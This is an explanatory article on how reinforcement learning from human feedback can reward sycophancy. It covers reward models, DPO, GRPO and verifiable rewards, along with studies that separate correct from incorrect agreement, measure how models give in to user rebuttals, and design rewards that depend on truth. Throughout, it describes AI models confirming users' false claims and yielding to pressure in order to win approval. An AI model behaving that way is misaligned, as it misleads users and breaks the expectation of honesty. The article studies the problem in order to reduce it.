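# Distinguishing correct from incorrect agreement in reward signals for language model training

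## How training turns approval into a reward

Large language models write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers first train them on huge quantities of writing, then train them again to be useful in conversation. In much of this second training, people, or other models standing in for people, judge the model's answers, and the training makes answers like the approved ones more likely. Approval is a reasonable guide because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But people also tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their judgements can learn to side with users regardless of the truth or the evidence. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Penalizing all agreement would not fix this, because users are often right and the model would learn to contradict them even then. A good training signal has to treat agreement with a true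 claim differently from agreement with a false one, and whether it can do so depends on how a person's approval is converted into a number.

Suppose a user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, am I right?" The capital is Canberra. Training shapes the model's reply in several stages, and we can follow this prompt through each one.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

After its first stage of training, a model does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and continues with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to predict those answers. The training objective is the same as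 before, but the text now consists entirely of questions and replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT later followed closely.

After fine-tuning, the model will answer the question about Sydney, but its answers will vary. The model is best understood as a distribution over possible answers to a prompt, which researchers call a policy. When asked many times, it will confirm Sydney in some answers and name Canberra in the rest. Fine-tuning on demonstrations gives no direct signal about which of the model's own answers is better.

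In pairwise comparison, developers sample two answers to the same prompt, such as one where the user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One answer reads, "Yes, you're right, Sydney is the capital." The other reads, "Not quite. The capital is Canberra, though Sydney is the largest city." An annotator, a person hired to judge answers, sees the prompt with both answers and picks one. The dataset contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the annotator's reasons or a label for whether the user's claim was true.

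Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to compare answers to about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had each contractor rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so more than a quarter of the choices might have gone the other way with a different contractor. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. This makes no difference to a contractor who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra, since the true answer is also the helpful one, but a contractor who isn't sure has to go by something else, such as how pleasant or confident each reply sounds.

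### The reward model

A pile of choices is not yet a reward. Training needs a number for any answer, including answers that no annotator has ever seen, and the usual way to get one is a formula from statistics called the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

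$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any score difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Conversely, the score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 80 out of 100 annotators prefer the Canberra answer, the odds are 4 to 1 and that answer leads by about 1.4. If 60 out of 100 prefer to hear that Sydney is right, the Sydney answer leads by about 0.4 even though it is wrong, because the formula uses only the annotators' preferences.

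The reward model is the network that supplies these scores. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

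When the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13 and the network hardly changes, but when it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is large. Each prompt has only a few comparisons, so the network has to generalise from features that chosen answers share across thousands of prompts. Accuracy can be one such feature, and so can agreement with the user if annotators chose agreeing answers often enough. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models generalise across people by splitting their annotators into five groups and training on four of them. The models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time.

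Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount to all the scores on one prompt, and a different amount on the next, changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training produces. A score of 3 on the Sydney prompt is therefore not comparable to a score of 3 on another prompt. To find out whether a reward model rewards agreement, one has to compare its scores for an agreeing answer and a correcting answer to the same prompt.

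Annotators are slow and expensive, so many developers now use another language model to compare responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, notes that the mathematics stays the same but the reward takes on the judging model's blind spots.

### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the policy. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The full sequence, from demonstrations to this step, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Almost every version adds a brake, the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution over answers moves away from that of the model it started from. Writing $\pi$ for the policy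 and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the starting model, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here β is the strength of optimisation. A larger β gives the penalty less weight, so training pushes harder towards high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this convention. Rafailov et al. and Lambert use β for the weight of the penalty, so their β is the inverse of this one.

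Training limits how far the policy can move from its starting point because the reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble those it learned from. Far from the starting point, the policy can find text that scores well for bad reasons.

The objective has an exact solution, which practical algorithms approximate:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

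Training reweights the starting model's distribution, multiplying the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the starting model confirms Sydney 20% of the time and names Canberra the other 80%, and the reward model scores the Sydney answer 1 point higher. The share of Sydney answers then rises to about 40% at β = 1 and about 83% at β = 3. If the reward model instead scores the Canberra answer 1 point higher, the share of Sydney answers falls to about 1% at β = 3.

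Developers can also get much of this effect without training, by using best-of-N selection. They draw N answers from the unchanged model, score them all, and show the user only the highest-scoring one. If the reward model favours Sydney, an answer confirming the mistake is shown whenever the sample contains at least one. With the same 20% starting share, the chance of this is 20% for one sample, 59% for four and 97% for sixteen. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection also reweights the starting distribution towards high scores, with N in the role of β, although the weights depend on an answer's rank among the possible answers, not its score.

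### Variants of the recipe

Three variations come up often enough in work on sycophancy to need a short introduction.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express an answer's score in terms of the policy. Up to a constant for each prompt, the score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only differences between scores, so the constant cancels, and one can train the policy directly on the annotators' pairs by making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The annotator who picked "Yes, you're right" has the same influence on the policy as before, but more directly.

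*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which changes how the training algorithm uses the scores. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt (64 in the original experiments), subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. An answer is therefore reinforced only if it scores above the group average. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every relative score under a right-or-wrong reward is zero. The model then learns nothing from the prompt, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, although the KL penalty still affects the update. So if a model always confirms Sydney, even an accurate reward would not correct it on this prompt.

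The third variation replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program extracts the answer, compares it with a known solution, and gives a fixed reward (10 in the *Tulu 3* experiments) if it is correct and zero otherwise. Adding a reward model's scores gave noisier results than using the program alone. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that such programs also make mistakes, rejecting some right answers and accepting some wrong ones. The programs also typically check only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it.

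Checkable rewards now make up a large part of the training of leading models, but approval is still used as a reward too. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model that Lambert treats as the best-documented example of its kind, went through a long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with checkable answers. A final mixed stage kept those checks for reasoning problems and added reward models trained on preferences for general use. A casual question about Australia that includes the user's opinion looks more like general use. It has a checkable answer, but somebody has to notice that and write the answer down before it can be used as a check.

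### The same reply to two prompts

If one word changes and the user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Canberra, am I right?", the best reply is "Yes, you are right," which was the worst reply to the original question. The wording of the approval and the user's pleasure in reading it are the same in both cases.

Consider a reward that depends only on whether the answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues define a measure of just this kind for their analysis, a quantity that records how strongly an answer endorses the user's stance and takes no account of whether the stance is true. If a reward consists of nothing else, the lead of an agreeing answer over a disagreeing one has to be the same on both prompts, because nothing that the reward depends on has changed. Suppose the starting model says yes to Sydney 20% of the time and yes to Canberra 90% of the time. The exact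 solution, with β = 3, then gives:

| Lead of agreeing over disagreeing answers | Says yes to Sydney | Says yes to Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change from the start) | 20% | 90% |
| +1 | 83% | 99% |
| −1 | 1% | 31% |

Rewarding agreement makes the model nearly always correct when the user is right and mostly wrong when the user is mistaken. Penalizing agreement fixes the Sydney error, but the model then contradicts a correct user more than two times out of three. Other values for the lead or for β change the numbers, but no single lead improves both columns, because any value that raises the share of agreement in one also raises it in the other.

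A learned reward model can in principle score agreement above disagreement on one prompt and below it on another, because it scores the prompt and answer together and starts out as a language model whose training text very probably named Australia's capital many times. Whether it does so depends on the comparisons it learned from, and on whether the annotators knew the answer and chose by it. The model should score disagreement higher when the user says the capital is Sydney, and agreement higher when the user says it is Canberra. That difference depends on a fact about Australia, which neither the user's tone nor the word "yes" reveals.

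## What makes an agreement correct

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines correct and incorrect agreement using the user's claim $c$, the model's answer $y$ and the true answer $y^*$. The model agrees when $y = c$. The agreement is correct when the claim is true ($c = y^*$) and incorrect when it is false ($c \neq y^*$). If a user writes, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5. What do you think 18 − 12 is?", an answer of 5 is an incorrect agreement and an answer of 6 is a correct disagreement.

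| | Answer is true ($y = y^*$) | Answer is false ($y \neq y^*$) |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees ($y = c$) | Correct agreement | Incorrect agreement |
| Model disagrees ($y \neq c$) | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

Vennemeyer and colleagues call the two kinds of agreement "genuine" and "sycophantic". "Correct" and "incorrect" are safer names, because "sycophantic" implies a reason for the agreement and the three symbols don't include one. In incorrect disagreement, the model either contradicts a user who is right or rejects the user's mistake and makes a different one.

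A model that agrees with a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 may be deferring to the user, or it may be bad at subtraction. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore count a case only if the model reliably gives the true answer to a neutral prompt, which asks the same question without the user's opinion. The true answer must be at least 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up and appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies. They offer this as a practical filter, not as a theory of what it means for a model to know something.

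### Correct and incorrect agreement inside the model

Correct and incorrect agreement can have the same wording, so a model might produce both through a single tendency to say yes. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this on nine sets of simple questions about arithmetic, Spanish vocabulary, which countries cities are in, and similar facts. They varied whether the user's claim was true and, independently, whether the reply flattered the user. Praise can't be checked against a true answer, so they introduced the users as mathematics professors at the California Institute of Technology. Calling a mathematics professor brilliant for a two-digit subtraction is excessive whether or not the answer is right.

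Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged the activations at the end of replies that showed a behaviour and subtracted the average for replies that did not. The difference is a direction, and a reply's position along it is its score for that behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, a reply with the behaviour outscored one without it about 60 to 80% of the time in the early layers and more than 97% of the time in the middle layers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

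The directions for correct and incorrect agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The similarity dropped to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. Praise had a separate direction throughout. The early layers seem to represent agreement in general, and later layers seem to distinguish agreeing with a truth from agreeing with a falsehood.

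A direction that sorts replies may play no part in producing them, so Vennemeyer and colleagues added each direction to the activations while the model was answering, a technique called steering. In Qwen3-30B, steering towards incorrect agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed the most affected other behaviour by only 1.0. Steering against correct agreement changed its rate by 8.7 points and the most affected other behaviour by 0.4. Two smaller models showed the same pattern, although steering praise in Llama-3.1-8B changed another behaviour by nearly 8 points. Erasing a behaviour's directions from the later layers made that behaviour undetectable but left the other two detectable.

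The two kinds of agreement differ by construction in whether the reply is true, so the separation might reflect only a general representation of true and false statements. The steering results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. If steering had pushed the model towards falsehood in general, it should also have made the model contradict users who were right, but correct agreement hardly changed. How the directions relate to honesty and deception remains open, as Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge.

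The effects were also much smaller outside the clean datasets. On questions about popular misconceptions, with no knowledge filter, Qwen3-30B endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of replies before steering. Steering against incorrect agreement reduced this to 45.3%, while correct agreement went from 6.2% to 6.0%. The steering was still selective, but it left most of the incorrect agreement in place.

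Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a model to defer out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and found a similar gap between text and activations. A classifier given only the replies identified the motive 57.8% of the time, while simple classifiers given the activations identified it every time from layer 14 onwards. But removing the directions that marked each motive changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%, so the behaviour did not require them.

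Developers usually build reward models from language models of this kind, so a reward model's activations can contain the information needed to score the same "yes" differently on two prompts, at least on questions that the reward model can answer by itself.

### Truth, the neutral answer and the evidence

The knowledge filter gives clean examples because when a model passes it and agrees with a true claim, the agreement also matches the neutral answer, meaning what the model would have said had the user expressed no view. Outside the filter, a model can agree with a true claim that differs from its neutral answer, or with a false claim that matches it. Neither the truth of the claim nor a match with the neutral answer guarantees that the agreement depends on evidence, meaning that the model would have disagreed if the evidence had pointed the other way.

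Four cases show how the properties combine. In one, the user asks when a library closes and pastes an official notice that contains a misprint.

| Case | Claim is true | Matches neutral answer | Depends on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows that Australia's capital is Canberra and confirms it | Yes | Yes | Only if it would have rejected Sydney |
| The model wrongly believes that the capital is Sydney and confirms it | No | Yes | Only if a good source would have changed its answer |
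| The model says Sydney, the user angrily insists on Canberra, and the model gives in | Yes | No | No |
| The model expects the library to close at six, reads the notice and accepts eight | No | No | Yes |

The ignorant model in the second row agrees incorrectly, but it isn't sycophantic, since the user's opinion made no difference. Rewarding it for ignoring the user's opinion wouldn't help, because it lacks the geographical knowledge. Another kind of ignorant model gives several different cities as its neutral answers and accepts whichever city the user names. If the user says Canberra, the agreement is correct, but mostly because of the user.

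Giving in to a user's anger is sycophantic even when it produces the right answer, because the same tone could have led the model to the wrong answer, Melbourne. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce this habit, which produces errors whenever the insistent user is wrong.

In the library notice example, by contrast, the agreement is incorrect because the claim is false, but it isn't sycophantic. The model trusted an official notice, as a careful person would have, and a model trained never to do so would be useless with any document newer than its training data. The definitions of correct and incorrect agreement therefore depend only on whether the claim is true, and sycophancy has to be judged separately.

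A single reply can't show whether a model checked a claim or simply agrees with everybody. If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, both kinds of model confirm it in the same words. To tell them apart, one has to change the claim or the evidence and see whether the answer changes with it.

### Changes of answer under rebuttal

Conversations in which a user disputes the model's answer produce many such cases. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions, then rebutted their answers. They call a change from a wrong answer to a right one progressive, and a change from a right answer to a wrong one regressive. They count both as sycophancy, and by that definition the models were sycophantic in 58.19% of cases.

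Progressive changes made up 43.52% of cases and regressive changes 14.66%. About three quarters of the changes counted as sycophancy in the headline figure were therefore corrections of a mistake after a user objected. In some of these cases, the model surely just gave in and happened to end up with the right answer, as in the Canberra example. But some of the rebuttals included a justification or citations, and dropping a wrong answer after reading a good justification is not a fault. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, a benchmark for longer conversations, object that SycEval uses a single label for both justified updates and capitulation.

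*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses SycEval but counts only the regressive changes, on the ground that a progressive change is not clearly an error. This is better for counting harm, but a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. The measure also doesn't fully separate capitulation from reasonable belief, since a convincing citation for a false answer can cause a regressive change too.

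Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sorting changes of answer by outcome cannot solve this. They judge a change by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer turned out to be true, because the model does not have the answer key and good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. Their standard is right for judging whether a model reasons well, but it doesn't replace the definition by truth. The person who arrives at a closed library has still been misled, and a training program with an answer key can check truth far more easily than it can check support.

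### A user's opinion as evidence

So far the user's opinion has looked like a distraction, to be ignored unless some argument comes with it. That is too strict. People often know what they are talking about, and the fact that somebody believes a claim is usually some reason to think it true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the size of the reason:

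$$\frac{P(c \mid \text{user asserts } c)}{P(\neg c \mid \text{user asserts } c)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(\neg c)} \times \frac{P(\text{user asserts } c \mid c)}{P(\text{user asserts } c \mid \neg c)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how often the user would make the claim if it were true divided by how often they would make it if it were false. Suppose a model assigns 90% to Canberra and 10% to Sydney, and the user says Sydney. If users are right 60% of the time on two-option questions like this one, the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. The odds for Sydney rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raises its probability from 10% to about 14%. The model should become slightly less confident in Canberra but still give it as the answer.

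If the user were right 95% of the time, the ratio would be 19, the probability of Sydney would rise to about 68%, and the model should switch. With two options, and a user whose mistakes are independent of the model's, the model should switch only if the user's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. Mistakes about Australia's capital are not independent, because people who get it wrong often name Sydney. Hearing Sydney from one more person is therefore weaker evidence than their general accuracy suggests.

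The same formula applies to pressure. If people insist as often when they are wrong as when they are right, insistence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability assigned to their claim. A claim of expertise is harder to weigh, because it should count as evidence if it is credible and experts are more often right on the question, but there is no general rule for how much.

### Measuring the extra weight of the user

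In practice nobody knows a user's likelihood ratio, so Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compared how models respond to a user's opinion and to a stranger's. They asked models for probabilities on three kinds of uncertain question: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a particular country. In the abstract condition, the prompt gave the relevant circumstances but no one's opinion. In the third-party condition, a person with a common first name believed in a certain outcome. In the user condition, "I" replaced the name. They treat the change in probability from the abstract to the third-party condition as the ordinary effect of hearing a view, and attribute any further change in the user condition to sycophancy.

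They measured shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, on which evidence of a given strength causes the same shift from any starting point. A shift of 0.4 takes a probability of 50% to about 60%, and a shift of 1.16 takes it to about 76%. These are the average shifts towards the stated opinion when each model gave a single direct estimate:

| Model | No opinion to user's opinion | No opinion to stranger's opinion | Stranger's opinion to user's opinion |
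|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.398 | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

The two parts do not add up exactly for every model. For GPT-4o-mini, the stranger's opinion accounted for about four fifths of the movement, and the extra shift for the user was small. The two small Llama models' estimates either did not move in response to the stranger's view or moved slightly away from it, but they moved a long way toward the user's. The extra shift for the user was statistically significant in every model. The proportions changed substantially when Atwell and colleagues sampled five estimates per question. The stranger's share fell from about 55% to 35% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose from nothing to about a third for Llama 3.2 1B.

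The comparison is a good control, but the part of the shift that a stranger's opinion also produces is not necessarily rational, because a model might give far too much weight to anybody's opinion. Atwell and colleagues also expect some sycophancy in the third-party condition, since a prompt that mentions a supporter of only one side may hint at what the user thinks. On the other hand, a real user may know more than a named stranger, particularly about their own life, which would justify some extra shift.

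Their other measure tests whether a model's probabilities are coherent. For an outcome $X$ and circumstances $E$, they asked the model for its initial probability of $X$ and for the probability of $E$ with and without $X$, then used these to calculate the probability it should give $X$ after learning $E$. The model's Bayesian error is the difference between that probability and the one it actually gives.

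The effect of the user's opinion on this error depended on where the model started. When GPT-4o-mini had already moved too far towards the outcome, a sycophantic shift increased its error by 0.097 on the probability scale. When it had not moved far enough, the shift reduced the error by 0.104. The average change over all questions was −0.012, so close to zero that the user's opinion would seem harmless from the average alone. Atwell and colleagues describe the reductions as being right for the wrong reason. They are the same phenomenon as giving in on Canberra, measured in probabilities.

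The calculated target accounts for the circumstances but gives the user's opinion zero weight, even though the argument for the approach is that an opinion is evidence. The measure can therefore show that the opinion moved a model away from what the circumstances alone imply, but it can't show that the model moved further than the opinion justified.

A training experiment shows why the comparison should include the stranger. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on its own most coherent estimates cut the gap between its shift towards the user and its shift towards the stranger from 1.163 to 0.120. But its shift towards the stranger rose from about zero to 0.657, so it still moved towards the user about two thirds as far as before. The gap narrowed mostly because the model had started to move towards the stranger too.

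### Is deference to users ordinary updating?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested the idea on stronger models, two from OpenAI (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5). They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option, and varied who endorsed it. Textbooks, professors and agreement between several independent sources all had far more influence than the user. If models deferred to users to please them, a textbook should have had less. When the prompt stated how often a source had been correct (20%, 50% or 90%), models followed sources with higher figures more often. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the professor's option more often than the user's.

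Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also varied the audience. Some prompts told the model that the user would see its answer, and others that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. This could also have happened if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers added comprehension questions and a small game in which the best move depended on who would see the reply.

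This is decent evidence that the models were not tailoring each answer to a watching user. Training could still be responsible, because a model that learned to agree when annotators rewarded agreement may keep agreeing when no one is there to approve. Ordinary updating also does not explain everything, because an unsupported claim still had more effect when it came from the user than from a friend or another uncredentialed person.

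The Bayesian account explains the pattern of movement fairly well, because more reliable sources have more influence and better evidence outweighs the user's word. It does not show what percentage of the movement is rational, since the experiments establish neither how reliable a user is nor how confident the model was to begin with. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad use Bayes' rule as a standard for what would be warranted, not as a description of how models work, and they decline to say how much weight a user deserves in cases between an obvious falsehood and a reliable correction.

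Deference and useful updating seem to share some mechanisms. Across a mix of true and false suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When suggestions came from credible sources, the rates were 27% and 98%, so Opus 5 was less deferential but also much harder to correct. In two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set to zero 1,000 weights (out of billions) that they had selected using only examples of sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer true corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, which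 suggests that the two behaviors share only some of their mechanisms.

This result is compatible with that of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could change incorrect agreement while leaving correct agreement almost unchanged, because the two studies tested different kinds of correct agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model could already answer, so agreeing correctly did not require the model to change its answer. In the pruning experiment, the model started with a wrong answer and had to take the right one from the prompt. An intervention against sycophancy can therefore leave a model able to confirm what it already knows but less able to learn from someone who corrects it.

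## What the reward should pay when the user is right, wrong or partly right

A reward has four payments to set, one for each combination of the model's verdict and the truth of the user's claim:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | $a$ | $b$ |
| Model rejects the claim | $c$ | $d$ |

If the model can identify with certainty whether a claim is true, the reward only has to be higher for agreeing with a true claim than for rejecting it ($a > c$), and higher for rejecting a false claim than for agreeing with it ($d > b$). But many different rewards meet both conditions, and they encourage quite different behavior when the model is uncertain.

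Suppose the model gives the claim a probability $q$ of being true, after allowing for whatever the user's word is worth as evidence. Agreeing then earns $qa + (1-q)b$ on average, and rejecting earns $qc + (1-q)d$. Agreeing is better when $q(a-c) > (1-q)(d-b)$, which rearranges to

$$q > \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold that the probability of a claim being true must exceed for agreement to earn the higher expected reward. The model loses $a-c$ by rejecting a true claim and $d-b$ by agreeing with a false one. With $a=d=1$ and $b=c=0$, the two losses are equal and the threshold is 1/2, so the model maximizes its expected reward by agreeing with claims to which it assigns a probability above 1/2.

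On any single training prompt, the claim is already true or false, so the reward for agreeing or rejecting is fixed. The probability matters because the model has to treat all the claims it is equally unsure about in the same way. If it assigns a 30% probability to each of 1,000 claims and 300 of them are true, agreeing with all of them earns a total reward of 300 and rejecting all of them earns 700, so training pushes it towards rejecting them.

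### Flat bonuses and flat penalties

Unconditional approval adds 0.5 to the reward whenever the model agrees, whether or not the claim is true. A crude defence against sycophancy subtracts 0.5 whenever the model agrees. Truth-conditioned approval adds 0.5 only when the model agrees with a true claim.

| Reward | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
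| Plus 0.5 for any agreement | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Minus 0.5 for any agreement | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Plus 0.5 for agreement with true claims | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

With the flat bonus, the model does best to agree with a claim it thinks is only 30% likely to be true, and with the flat penalty it does best to reject one it thinks is 70% likely. Under a flat bonus of $k$, the model does best to agree when it gives the claim a probability above $(1-k)/2$. A flat penalty is a negative $k$, so it raises this threshold as much as an equal bonus lowers it. A model that gives Sydney a 10% chance of being Australia's capital keeps rejecting that claim until the bonus reaches 0.8. At a bonus of 1, the threshold is zero and the model does best to always agree. At a penalty of 1, it does best to reject even claims it is almost certain are true.

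Truth-conditioned approval behaves better, though it isn't neutral either. A bonus of $k$ for correct agreement alone puts the bar at $1/(2+k)$, which falls as the bonus grows but never reaches zero, so a model that is sure a claim is false always earns more by rejecting it. To keep the bar at 1/2, the reward has to pay the same bonus for correct rejections. (A penalty of 0.5 for agreeing with false claims only, a design that belongs with rewards that use a known answer, raises the bar to 0.6.)

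A bar of 1/2 is right only when the two mistakes are equally bad. If confirming a wrong drug dose does four times as much harm as disputing a right one, then $d-b$ should be four times $a-c$ and the bar should be 0.8. A developer may therefore want a high bar. The problem with a flat penalty is that it raises the bar by the same amount for drug doses and capital cities, without requiring anyone to decide how bad either mistake is.

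### Training with a suggestible evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a reward with this fault. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check one-digit additions. Each prompt contained a problem and the user's answer, which was right about half the time, and the model could reply only that the user was correct or incorrect. The reward imitated an evaluator whose inclination to believe the user was set by a suggestibility score $s$. The reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer, 0 for rejecting a right one, $s$ for confirming a wrong one, and the larger of 1 and $s$ for confirming a right one.

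For $s$ below 1, this means $a=1$, $b=s$, $c=0$ and $d=1$, so the bar is $(1-s)/(2-s)$. It is 1/2 for an evaluator who cannot be swayed ($s=0$), 1/3 at $s=0.5$, and 0 at $s=1$. When $s$ is above 1, confirming any answer earns a higher reward than the best possible rejection.

During training, Harris and colleagues drew $s$ evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 and labelled each prompt with the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage of the maximum, so the labels ranged from 33% to 100%. At test time they set the label to 0%, hoping the model would behave as if a strict evaluator were marking it. They compared this model with one trained without labels and one trained on shuffled labels unrelated to the reward.

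The two comparison models could respond only to the average reward. Because the average of $s$ is 1, confirming a wrong answer earned the same average reward as rejecting it, while confirming a right answer earned more than rejecting it. Confirming was therefore the better choice whenever the user had any chance of being right, so the reward gave these models no incentive to start correcting users.

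| Model | Wrong answers confirmed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels, tested at 0% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The middle column seems to be a share of all prompts, since it and the accuracy add up to exactly 100% for the untrained model. Only about half the prompts contained a wrong answer, so the first three models confirmed nearly every wrong answer, and the last confirmed just over 40% of them. The last model's figure is a misleading average of nine training runs. In six, the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. If those three remained near 47%, the other six averaged about 9%.

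The effect is real, but the model generalised less far than the unseen 0% label suggests. Whenever the label was between 33% and 67%, $s$ was below 1 and the reward already favoured rejecting wrong answers, so the model only had to do at 0% what it had learned to do at 40%. A 7-billion-parameter model also has very little uncertainty about one-digit sums, so the experiment hardly tests where the threshold for agreeing falls when a model is unsure. In a companion experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted writing, with labels that described the slant, then asked for unbiased writing. The model trained with labels was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the one trained without them and 82.0% for the model before any of this training. The labels therefore recovered slightly less than half of the even-handedness lost by training on slanted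 data.

A developer who knew $s$ could also repair the reward directly. For $s$ below 1, subtracting $s/2$ from the reward for every agreement cancels the evaluator's bias and returns the bar to exactly 1/2. But developers don't know how suggestible real annotators are, and suggestibility presumably varies from question to question. Labels describing the evaluator require some of the same knowledge, though Harris and colleagues argue that it is easier to describe how one gives feedback than to give feedback without flaws. They also concede that a model may discount a label for a kind of evaluator that was absent from its training.

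### Why the data need both right and wrong users

Even a well-chosen reward can train a model to agree with users regardless of what they claim, if too many users in the training data are right. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, 80% of users are right, and the model gets 75% of claims right when it judges for itself. Over 100 prompts, the model scores 75 by judging and 80 by always agreeing, so training favours always agreeing.

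The bar leads to the same result. Out of 100 claims, the model judges 35 to be false, but only 15 of those are false and the other 20 are true. A claim the model judges false therefore still has a 57% chance of being true, which is above 1/2.

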